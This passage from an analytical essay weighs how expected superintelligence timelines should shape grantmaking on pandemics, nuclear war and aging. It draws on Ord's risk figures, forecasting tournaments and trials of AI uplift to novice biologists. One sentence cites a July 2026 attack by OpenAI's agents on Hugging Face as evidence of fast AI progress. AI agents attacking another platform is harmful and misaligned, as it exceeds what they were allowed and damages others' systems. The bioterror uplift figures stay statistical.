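The second rule is to remove a bottleneck that AI will leave in place, such as a law, a clinical trial or a shortage of factories. Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, gives an example from his own field, alternatives to animal products. If AI speeds up research on cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, science will no longer be the main obstacle, and work on policy and regulation will become more valuable. Suppose a law allowing companies to sell the meat matters only if the meat becomes cheap enough to compete. If AI raises the chance of that from 20% to 80%, the law becomes four times as valuable. A commenter in the ScienceMon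 discussion suggested similar work in medicine, including reforming clinical trials and helping poor countries get new treatments quickly.

The difficulty is knowing which bottlenecks AI will leave, though here too legal obstacles seem likelier to last than physical ones.

The third rule is to protect the transition. The same commenter warned that countries could get into a nuclear war while fighting over who gets to deploy superintelligence, and suggested work to ease international tensions. Suppose the risk of nuclear war is 0.5% in an ordinary year but 2% in each of the five years around the arrival of superintelligence. An agreement that cuts the risk by a tenth would then do as much good in those five years as in twenty ordinary ones. Even if superintelligence ended the risk afterwards, most of the reason for making the agreement would remain. The agreement would have to be in force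 before the crisis, so negotiators would need to start early.

The last rule is to prefer projects that stay valuable whether superintelligence comes early or late. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a good example, since it helps against attackers whether or not they use AI. Suppose screening does 60 units of good if superintelligence comes early and 70 if it comes late, while the fifteen-year vaccine platform does 4 if it comes early and 100 if it comes late. Screening is then the better choice if the chance of early arrival is above 35%. The director needs to know roughly whether the chance is above or below 35%, but doesn't need a precise forecast.

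This rule matters most to people who can do only one thing, such as researchers choosing a career. A foundation with fifty grants can fund some projects that suit an early arrival and others that suit a late one, so rejecting an excellent project merely because it fails in one case would be a mistake.

### Getting protective tools sooner

Advanced AI might also produce some of the defenses against pandemics and war, and people could try to get those defenses early. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up three kinds of AI tool. The first would help people understand what is happening, for example through better forecasts. The second would help rival groups reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. The third would target particular dangers, for example by automating research on AI safety or detecting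 dangerous pathogens.

Speeding up a useful tool can matter even if companies would eventually build it anyway. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept that nobody is likely to bring a key tool forward by decades, and that in some cases the gain may be only weeks or months. But when AI is advancing quickly, a few months can determine whether the protection arrives before the danger. Suppose AI that helps people design pathogens appears in two years, and a tool that catches their DNA orders would appear six months later. If the risk of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year in between, getting the tool six months sooner avoids a 1% risk.

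People can speed up the development of an AI tool without building better general AI. They can collect the data it will need, design tests of how well it works, persuade companies to give it computing power, or prepare institutions to use it. In nuclear arms control, governments might accept an AI inspector they trust not to leak military secrets, but they would first have to agree on its design. The director of the pandemic foundation could pay for a collection of safe and suspicious DNA orders, so that developers could train a screening tool as soon as the underlying models were good enough. A funder can do such things alone, while slowing down a dangerous application often requires wide agreement.

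Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think around 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and that the right share could later exceed half. They give reasons for a large shift but no calculation behind the 30%. They also warn that some of these tools could help a small group gain and keep power, and that some current work will soon be obsolete. If a task can wait until AI can do it cheaply, they suggest working on something else in the meantime. So they accept part of the argument for leaving problems to AI, but apply it to tasks rather than whole fields.

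Others would reshape the work more drastically. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a much shorter time. They say this would create problems such as new weapons of mass destruction, governments that use AI to rule autocratically, and the treatment of digital minds, and that people can't always leave such problems to later AI. This fits MacAskill's advice that effective altruists should look beyond traditional safety research. The first project listed in Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* is an independent organization to test the character of AI systems, including their honesty about evidence and whether they refuse requests appropriately.

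The argument is strongest for questions about power. People can leave vaccine design to a trustworthy superintelligence, but if a small group already controls that system, the group may never let anyone else decide how to use it. Work on these questions has to come before the transition for the same reason that alignment does. Most of this work is new, so it gives a pandemic funder a reason to add projects or change fields rather than keep its existing ones.

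### Which arrival date to plan for

The best mix of work depends on when AI arrives, but planning for the most likely date isn't always right, because people may be able to do more good if AI arrives at another time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines a strategy's "leverage" as its expected impact if AI arrives at a given time. It compares the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

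As in the objection to maxipok, work can either make survival more likely or make the future better. If P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover and V is the value of the future without one, the overall value is P × V. Raising P by a small amount ΔP adds ΔP × V, and raising V by ΔV adds P × ΔV.

Two researchers each estimated V by multiplying their guesses for four probabilities: avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, having enough people with good values in charge, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining. On this scale, a near-best future has a value of 1.

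| Arrival of automated AI research | First researcher's V | Second researcher's V |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

So if AI takeover is avoided, the future is worth about 30% more with a 2035 arrival than a 2027 one according to the first researcher, and about 50% more according to the second. An arrival in 2027 would probably be more sudden, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power and gives institutions less time to respond. An arrival in 2045 does worse mainly because Forethought expects authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. (The first researcher's own inputs for 2045 actually multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, which makes 2035 about 75% better than 2045 instead of the published 93%.)

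These estimates are very uncertain. The two researchers differ by a factor of almost five on the value of a 2027 arrival, and they write that they could easily have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on another day. They consider the method more important than the result.

Given the 30–50% gap, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 should focus on a 2027 arrival only if they could cut the risk by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may well be able to do this. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before new organizations exist and new researchers have trained. They should plan for a date closer to 2035, when they may also be able to pay for large amounts of AI labor. People trying to improve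 how the future goes if there is no takeover should tentatively plan for 2045.

Forethought points out that the test leaves out how likely each date is. Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by twice as much if advanced AI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in 2035, but thinks 2035 is three times as likely. If the future is also worth 40% more in the 2035 case, planning for 2035 does about twice as much good.

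Pandemic defense mostly helps in futures without a takeover, and it does more good the longer people have to wait for superintelligence. Both are reasons to expect it to be most valuable if superintelligence arrives late, so a director who keeps a large pandemic program is partly betting on a late arrival. The two researchers gave it a fairly small role in any case, putting the value lost to catastrophes other than takeover at 1.5–3% for a 2027 arrival and 4.5–5% for 2045. Even a loss that small can be worth reducing if doing so takes few resources.

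### Advice for funders outside AI

Conrad wrote for grantmakers in fields such as global health and animal welfare, and assumed that they weren't about to switch to AI safety. He thought there was at least a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive within one to six years. His reasons included shorter timelines from prominent forecasters, faster work at AI companies, and the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. He was about 70% confident in some version of his main claim, that these grantmakers should be preparing more.

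He advises them to ask what the main bottleneck in their field would be if science progressed very fast, and to make more grants that would still work in that case. He also advises them to read enough about AI to notice important changes, use AI agents to do perhaps ten times as much background research for each grant, and get to know people who work on AI. If a crisis then made it clear that everyone should switch, as happened with COVID in March 2020, they would have less to learn.

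Conrad's most ambitious suggestion is to look outside existing strategies for projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as a normal grant if AI arrives soon. With a 25% chance of early arrival, a project at the lower end is worth 2.5 normal grants even if it does no good otherwise. But he doesn't name such a project or explain how to estimate its benefits. A grantmaker who searches for projects that look a hundred times better than usual will find many whose benefits someone has overestimated.

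The stronger part of his case is a recent failure to plan. He writes that in 2023 and 2024, funders in global health and climate mostly didn't prepare for a second Trump presidency, though it had about a 50% chance of happening. They were caught off guard when the government dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID and repealed most of the main climate law. Funders can lose a great deal by ignoring an event that is as likely as not, even if they can't prevent it.

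### Why stay in another field?

A commenter called Dicentra found Conrad's advice reasonable but strange, and asked why someone who becomes convinced that transformative AI is near wouldn't reconsider working in another field at all.

Conrad agreed that they should, and said he had been thinking about it himself. But he expected few to switch, mainly because grantmakers have a comparative advantage in the field they know. An AI funder would arguably do better to hire someone with years of experience at an AI nonprofit. He also cited personal identity and organizational reasons, and admitted that his approach might still be a form of denial.

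Comparative advantage is a good reason for some people to stay in their current field. Suppose an animal welfare grantmaker gets 20% better results from a $10 million budget than her likely replacement would, but would do only 3% better than the next-best candidate for an AI job with the same budget. AI grants would have to do almost seven times as much good per dollar to justify her move. People who retrain also have less time to use their new skills if advanced AI arrives soon. Two years of retraining would take up a tenth of the remaining time if AI is twenty years away, but two-thirds of it if AI is three years away.

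Donors have less reason to stay, because they can hire experienced AI grantmakers. Conrad's other reasons explain why people don't switch but don't show that they shouldn't. So a grantmaker could reasonably stay in animal welfare while advising a flexible donor to give some or all of the money to AI work.

### Mistakes in each direction

Suppose a pathogen laboratory does 10 units of good a year, and the same money would do 6 units in another field that AI won't take over. The director closes the laboratory and moves the money to that field because AI seems about to make the laboratory unnecessary. Three years later, it is clear that AI hasn't done so. Because the staff have left, rebuilding takes another five years at the usual yearly cost. The mistake loses 4 units of good in each of the first three years and 10 in each of the next five, 62 in total.

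If the director keeps the laboratory open, but AI immediately makes it unnecessary and the foundation takes a year to notice, the loss is only 6 units. Closing the laboratory is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that AI is about to replace it is above 91%. In general, waiting until AI is doing a job is safer than stopping the work because AI might soon do it, at least where rebuilding would take years.

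This reasoning doesn't work if the money could do 12 units of good a year in AI safety. The laboratory is then the worse choice, even while it is still useful. Keeping it open for five years does 10 fewer units of good than funding AI safety would. The foundation can't make up the difference later if superintelligence has arrived by then, because it will be too late to make the launch safer.

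## Whether AI would lower the other existential risks, and when

The size of the other existential risks limits how much AI could help by reducing them. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the 5/6 chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the 9/10 chance of avoiding one from AI multiplied by the chance of avoiding one from any other source. The chance of avoiding one from any other source must then be about 93%, which puts the other risks at about 7% combined. Even if a superintelligence arrived tomorrow and eliminated them all, humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century would rise by only about seven percentage points.

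Ord explained the AI figure to Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of the future. So on his numbers, building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of losing control and could remove at most a 7% risk from other causes this century. If nobody built it and the other risks stayed at 7% a century, they would take about three centuries to add up to 20%. People therefore have a reason to build superintelligence eventually, but also a lot of time to make it safer first.

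### What the 7% consists of

Engineered pandemics and nuclear war make up less than half of the non-AI risk in Toby Ord's table of existential risks. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, highlighted two vaguer entries, one in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and one in 50 for a group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. (Ord rounded his entries, so the non-AI ones add up to nearly 9%.) How AI would change a danger that nobody can describe is hard to predict. AI might even cause some of the dangers in these two entries, since advanced AI could speed up the invention of nanotechnology or help a dictator stay in power forever.

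The 7% may already include some help from AI. Suppose Ord expected a safe superintelligence in 40% of futures, as his 50% and 80% imply, and thought it would arrive halfway through the century and end the other risks. Those risks would then last for 80% of the century on average, and without AI's help they would come to about 9% instead of 7%. This would make the possible benefit only slightly larger.

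He certainly assumed that people would help reduce the risk. His estimate of one in six accounts for humanity starting to take the dangers seriously, and he put the risk at about one in three if people mostly keep ignoring them. The response he expects therefore lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points, though part of that response is making AI safer.

### Lower estimates

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast global dangers and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts and others superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Rose Hadshar and the institute compared the superforecasters' median answers with Ord's. A catastrophe here means more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

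| Risk | Ord, existential catastrophe within 100 years | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.1% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.01% | 0.002% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| All risks | 16.7% | 1% | 9% |

Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is over 300 times the superforecasters'. A small part of the gap arises because Ord counts a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction, and looks about twenty years further ahead. The rest is real disagreement, which also affects which risk AI would have to reduce. Ord thinks engineered pandemics are far more dangerous than nuclear war, whereas *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both experts and superforecasters in the tournament thought engineered pandemics were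 less likely than nuclear war to cause either a catastrophe or extinction. If the tournament is right, much more of the benefit has to come from preventing nuclear war, which is probably harder to leave to AI.

Subtracting AI from the superforecasters' total leaves roughly 0.6% for everything else by 2100, or a little under 0.01% a year, though this is only a rough estimate because medians don't strictly subtract. At that rate, the impersonal delay formula gives an optimal delay of roughly 60 years if the initial AI risk is 50%. But people who think the other risks are small tend to think AI is less dangerous too. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters put the extinction risk from AI by 2100 at 1% if human-level AI arrives by 2070. So on their estimates, as on Ord's, the AI transition adds more risk this century than eliminating all the other risks would remove.

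The experts were gloomier. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, their median was a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. Later events haven't so far shown which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on those questions, it might not be any good at forecasting extinction.

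For people who care only about existing lives, the catastrophe column is the relevant one. Excluding AI, the superforecasters' total is about 7%. If each catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the minimum to count as one, the expected loss by 2100 would be 0.7% of the population, or roughly one year of ordinary deaths. If each killed half of humanity, the expected loss would be about four years of ordinary deaths. On the person-affecting view, preventing these disasters therefore matters much less than curing aging, though it would still be a great achievement.

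Ord has not published new numbers, but in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he said that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the changes in pandemic and AI risk were mixed.

### How AI could help against pandemics

AI could help people notice an outbreak sooner. Ord was excited about metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as wastewater or dust from an airport air conditioner, and compares it with known organisms. A new sequence that keeps becoming more common is a warning sign, possibly before anyone has symptoms. AI could search these data and judge which unfamiliar sequences look dangerous. If infections double every four days, an outbreak found 20 days earlier will have infected about 1/32 as many people.

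AI could also speed up the response to a pandemic. Before COVID, developing a vaccine usually took ten years or more, and experts expected a COVID vaccine to take at least two. Several were ready within one, which shows that defenses can improve much faster than experts expect. AI might shorten the design stage further. When Ord was writing his book, biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted 200 million. Ord says that this has no direct effect on existential risk, but it shows how quickly AI can do some biological work that used to take people years.

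Finally, AI could help stop attackers from getting materials. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, proposes screening all orders of synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 letters, and building a central AI system that could spot a dangerous sequence split across several orders. A single supplier can't easily do that because it sees only its own customers' orders.

Some of the most promising defenses against pandemics hardly need AI. Ord recommends filtering indoor air and killing germs with ultraviolet light that may be safe for skin and eyes. These measures work against pathogens nobody has seen before, require little from the public and reduce ordinary colds and flu. They also don't help attackers, as some vaccine research might. But people have to install them in millions of buildings, and AI would not make up for governments that won't fund measures that already work. Ord was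 disappointed by how little the British and American governments spent on biodefense after COVID.

### How much AI helps attackers

AI can explain how to make a pathogen as well as how to detect one. Very few people want to cause a pandemic, but as the number who could cause one grows, so does the chance that one of them wants to. Ord warned in 2024 that language models would make that number grow faster unless developers removed the models' dangerous abilities.

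The best direct evidence is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a working laboratory. The tasks used a harmless virus to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. Neither group received a protocol.

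The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55% without it), but the models often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. Both groups said YouTube had been more useful than any single model.

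This is reassuring, but less so than the headline numbers make it seem. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger proportion of people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. So AI probably helped a little, and the trial can't rule out that it helped quite a lot.

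Tests done on computers gave very different results from the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. The laboratory trial included OpenAI's o3 among its models. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, notes that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

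Knowing what to do is evidently different from being able to do it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, also describes lack of skill, rather than lack of knowledge, as often the main barrier for untrained people. That barrier would matter much less if AI could direct laboratory robots, which is one reason Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, so their trial measured the effect of older models.

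### From laboratory skill to the risk of an epidemic

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial. The median guess was that 12% would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, people lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. (Large means at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.)

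The forecasters said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They didn't expect that result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts could well be too low, since progress on biology benchmarks has tended to outpace forecasts.

An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had more worrying results. The median estimate from its 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. But the laboratory trial suggests that a model can do very well on such tests without helping novices much with lab work, so the experts might have given test scores less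 weight if they had seen the trial's results.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by people acting alone. It supposes that AI enables another 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan attacks. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year by the report's estimate. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, far below Ord's figure of over 25 million for COVID.

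None of these figures is an estimate of existential risk. Most of the risk in Ord's one-in-30 estimate comes from people who would try to design something much worse than nature produces, for example in a military program or a cult that wants to kill everyone. A novice who can copy a known virus doesn't add much to that danger, but a trained team that uses AI to help design a new one might add a lot. A trial with undergraduates can't measure how much.

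### Nuclear war

Nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to end humanity. Ord rated its existential risk as low partly because there is no scientifically known way for a war with current arsenals to cause extinction. He has since become more worried because the arsenals may grow. In 2024, he pointed out that the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia would expire in two years and couldn't be renewed again. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on reducing nuclear risk, had also stopped paying for it.

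AI could help rivals check whether each is keeping an agreement, for example by comparing satellite images, shipping records and readings from sensors at weapons sites. It could also help negotiators look for terms that each side prefers to conflict. Better warning systems might prevent some false alarms. Wiblin and colleagues retell a US airman's claim that during a false alarm in 1962, two men had orders to shoot a lieutenant if he kept refusing to abort a launch. But automation could make such an episode worse if it left nobody with the time or authority to stop the launch.

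AI might also weaken deterrence, which works only if each side believes that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. Missile submarines provide much of that assurance because they are hard to find. A government that knew or feared that a rival's AI could track its submarines might build more warheads or prepare to launch at the first warning. Fear could lead it to do this years before the tracking worked, if it ever did.

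The race to build AI creates another reason to attack. Suppose a government values its present position at 100 points and its position after a rival gains a decisive lead in AI at 20. Attacking now, perhaps by destroying the rival's data centers, would be worth 30 points after counting the damage from retaliation. By these numbers, waiting is better unless the government thinks the rival has more than an 87.5% chance of gaining the lead. If AI makes a first strike more effective, raising its value to 50 points, the threshold falls to 62.5%.

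In the same invented example, coming second is worth 60 points under an agreement in which the rival credibly promises to share the benefits and leave the government in place. Waiting is then better however likely the rival is to win. Such a promise is hard to make credible because a country with a decisive lead could break it. Inspectors would therefore probably need access to that country's AI systems before it had the lead.

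### War between great powers

Great-power war matters for existential risk even if nobody uses nuclear weapons. Ord thinks the prospect of such wars contributes more than a percentage point of existential risk over the next century, over ten times his figure for nuclear war. War could lead governments to develop biological weapons or to deploy AI before it is safe. If AI makes war between the United States and China more likely, it would probably raise several other risks at the same time.

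This also complicates the earlier calculations. Aird noted that it was unclear whether Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI included cases in which AI upsets the nuclear balance without seeking power. If it didn't, some of the risk from AI belongs among the "other" risks, which may then exceed 7% in a world that is building superintelligence. The risks also wouldn't be independent.

### When help comes after harm

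Suppose AI multiplies the risk from engineered pandemics by five, as in the experts' estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%, and this lasts ten years before better AI ends the risk completely. If Ord's one in 30 is spread evenly over a century, those ten years carry a risk of about 1.7%, which is still lower than the 3.3% for the whole century without AI. If the higher risk lasted 20 years, the two totals would be equal. If AI only brought the risk back to its old level after ten years, the century's total would rise to about 4.7%.

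Defenses that work now matter most in the most dangerous years. If AI helps attackers five years before it helps defenders, those five years carry as much risk as 25 ordinary ones. A stockpile of protective masks that lasts those five years would then prevent five times as much harm as it would have without AI, provided the masks work against the new pathogens. The 50-year pandemic project could keep its full value in this way, even if superintelligence later ends the risk.

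Building AI faster wouldn't necessarily shorten the dangerous period. Suppose AI will be able to help attackers in four years, and installing clean-air systems takes ten years whatever happens with AI, which leaves a gap of six years. If AI progress doubles in speed, AI can help attackers in two years and the gap grows to eight. A defense that is mainly software might benefit from the faster pace. If a tool for screening DNA orders would have come two years after the danger, it would now come one year after it. So people who want AI sooner to end pandemics should first ask which defenses would speed up with it, because those that require factories, construction or new laws may not.

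The risk during the gap also depends on who gets the most capable models first. If developers give them to vaccine makers and DNA suppliers a year before anyone else, they can use that year to prepare defenses. This works only as long as nobody steals the models or releases equally good ones to the public.

### Would superintelligence end the time of perils?

The benefit within this century is at most a few percentage points, so the larger hope is that superintelligence would keep humanity safe for a very long time afterwards. Risk would fall somewhat even without AI's help, because Ord's one-in-ten risk from AI comes from a transition that humanity goes through only once. But with the remaining risk of 7% a century, humanity would still last only about 1,250 more years on average.

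Thorstad disputes the claim that high existential risk makes reducing it more valuable, and argues that the time of perils hypothesis can rescue the claim only in a quite extreme form, in which the risk falls steeply, falls early and stays low. A small calculation shows how much each condition matters. It starts just after the transition to superintelligence and puts the other risks at 7.4% a century, the unrounded figure from Ord's numbers.

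| What happens after the transition | Average further survival |
|---|---|
| Risk stays at 7.4% a century | 1,250 years |
| Risk falls to 1% at once | 9,900 years |
| Risk falls to 0.01% at once | 1 million years |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after ten more centuries | 460,000 years |
| Risk falls to 0.01% after fifty more centuries | 23,000 years |
| Risk falls to 0.01% at once, but the safe order has a 1% chance of ending each century | 11,000 years |

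A sevenfold fall in risk still gives humanity less than a hundredth of the million years in the third row. A short delay does little damage, and humanity keeps nearly half of its expected future even if the safe period begins a thousand years late. Whether the safe period lasts matters much more. A 1% chance per century that the safe order ends, with the old risk then returning for good, destroys about 99% of the expected future. Very few human institutions have lasted a thousand years, and the safe order would have to last far longer.

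People who expect superintelligence to end the time of perils can reply that AI would be unlike any earlier institution. Officials die, forget and change their minds, but an AI system could keep exact copies of its goals and check them against one another for errors. It could watch for dangerous weapons everywhere and act within seconds. It could also help people settle other planets, as Bostrom suggested. An order maintained by such a system might plausibly have a chance of failing far below 1% a century.

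That is a good reply to the claim that nothing could last long enough. But it again assumes that one AI, or a group of cooperating AIs, would be in control, rather than several rivals with weapons nobody has invented yet. The features that would make the order safe would also make it hard to correct. A permanent order would preserve any bad values its founders had and any mistakes they made. On Ord's definition, a dystopia that nobody can ever escape is itself an existential catastrophe.

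Ord thinks humanity might also become safe without superintelligence. He expects it to take decades of work on norms, treaties and institutions to reach what he calls "existential security", a state in which the risk is low and stays low. He thinks the present danger will last a handful of centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce it or fail to survive it. Only the reduction in risk that would not have happened without AI counts as its benefit. If people would have reached existential security in three centuries anyway, superintelligence spares them the risk of those three centuries, which is about 20% on Ord's figures, rather than the risk of all later time.

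This is again about as large as the risk he assigns to the transition. So even someone who fully accepts the time of perils hypothesis needs a further reason to hurry, such as the belief that people would never make themselves safe without AI.

### Signs that defense is overtaking attack

A few years without a large human-caused epidemic would be weak evidence that the risk is low. If the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. People who wait for attacks to show which estimate is right will find out much too late, so they need to measure attackers' and defenders' abilities directly.

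Researchers could repeat the laboratory trial with each new generation of models, and with trained biologists as well as novices. If AI kept making little difference to what people can do in the lab, the bad years might be mild or never come. A fivefold difference would be strong evidence that attackers were gaining. Since safe versions of such trials take months, they would have to begin soon after each important release.

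Defenses need tests too. One team could use the latest AI to disguise harmless stand-ins for dangerous DNA orders while another uses it to screen them. If the share that gets through falls with each new generation of models, AI is helping the screeners more than the team trying to evade them. Other tests could measure how many people are infected before a monitoring network notices a new pathogen, and how long it takes to go from a genetic sequence to a billion doses of vaccine. The vaccine test should include production because designing a vaccine in an afternoon would help little if making the doses still took a year.

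The best sign that AI is lowering the risk of nuclear war would be rival governments allowing AI-assisted inspections of weapons and large data centers, and then cutting their arsenals. When Ord wrote his book, warhead numbers had been falling since 1986. If they rise while governments shorten the time their leaders have to decide on a launch, then even if AI has become very good at drafting treaties, it is probably not making nuclear war less likely.

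## Whether AI would cure aging, and when

For people who care mainly about those now alive, most of the reason to develop advanced AI quickly is the hope of curing aging. The strength of that reason depends on whether advanced AI would produce a cure and how long people would have to wait for it.

### The argument for a fast cure

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing the robots or people who carry them out. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology would make the progress that human biologists would have made in 50 to 100.

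His main reason is the way biology advances. He thinks more than half of its progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. So he expects a large supply of brilliant researchers to make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He is very skeptical that they could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

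Amodei's list of likely results includes preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to 150. He notes that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. He adds that once people live to 150, research might extend their lifespans by more than a year every year, though biology may not allow it.

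Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicts a golden age of discovery within 10 to 15 years, with cures for serious diseases, according to Salkunrakentaja's *DeepMindin johtaja ennustaa* (2026). He thinks simulation could make drug development up to a thousand times more efficient. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that has raised billions of dollars. NDTV Profit's *Can AI Solve All Disease?* reports that the company's mission is to "Solve All Disease".

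PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes Amodei as saying at Davos in 2025 that AI might double human lifespan in five to ten years if ordinary research would have doubled it in a hundred. If a century of ordinary research would only get people to 100, then a century's worth of research by AI would also get them to 100, just sooner. Evidence from rats and turtles doesn't settle whether ordinary research would double human lifespan in a century, because it shows that some animals can live longer, not that a drug could make people do so.

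### Why curing diseases adds few years

The 20th-century rise in life expectancy gives less reason than it seems to expect further gains, because much of it came from preventing deaths in childhood. A child saved from diphtheria may live another seventy years, but an 80-year-old saved from cancer may die of a stroke three years later. Amodei acknowledges the difference but expects the long trend to continue.

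In adults, the yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. If cancer causes a fifth of deaths at every age, curing it would lower that risk by a fifth. A 70-year-old would then have the risk that someone about two and a half years younger has now. This is close to the result of a 1990 paper in *Science*, in which the demographer S. Jay Olshansky and two colleagues calculated that eliminating all cancer would add a little over three years to American life expectancy.

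Halving the risk of death from every cause would add about eight years to life expectancy. To double the lifespan this way, by adding 75 years, medicine would have to cut the risk at every age to less than one six-hundredth of its present level. So doubling the lifespan requires slowing aging itself, as does reaching the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's model.

How much risk from AI would be worth taking depends heavily on how much it would extend people's lives. By his launch-or-never rule, adding three years to the average 40 remaining would justify a risk of about 7%, doubling the remaining years would justify 50%, and a full cure for aging would justify 97%. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer but not aging therefore has a much weaker reason to hurry.

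In a 2024 study, Olshansky and several colleagues examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They found that life expectancy had been rising more slowly since 1990, and concluded that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological aging. This weakens forecasts that extrapolate the old trend, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because he expects AI to slow aging.

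### From an idea to a longer life

Between a clever idea and a longer life there are at least seven steps, and intelligence helps with some much more than others.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searching existing data for what drives aging | Collecting data nobody has yet |
| Designing a therapy | Generating and comparing molecules | Making and testing the best ones |
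| Animal tests | Choosing better experiments and running many at once | Waiting for animals to age |
| Human trials | Picking better candidates and patients | Waiting for benefits and harms to appear |
| Approval | Preparing and checking the evidence | Decisions by regulators, changes in the law |
| Manufacture | Designing simpler processes | Building factories |
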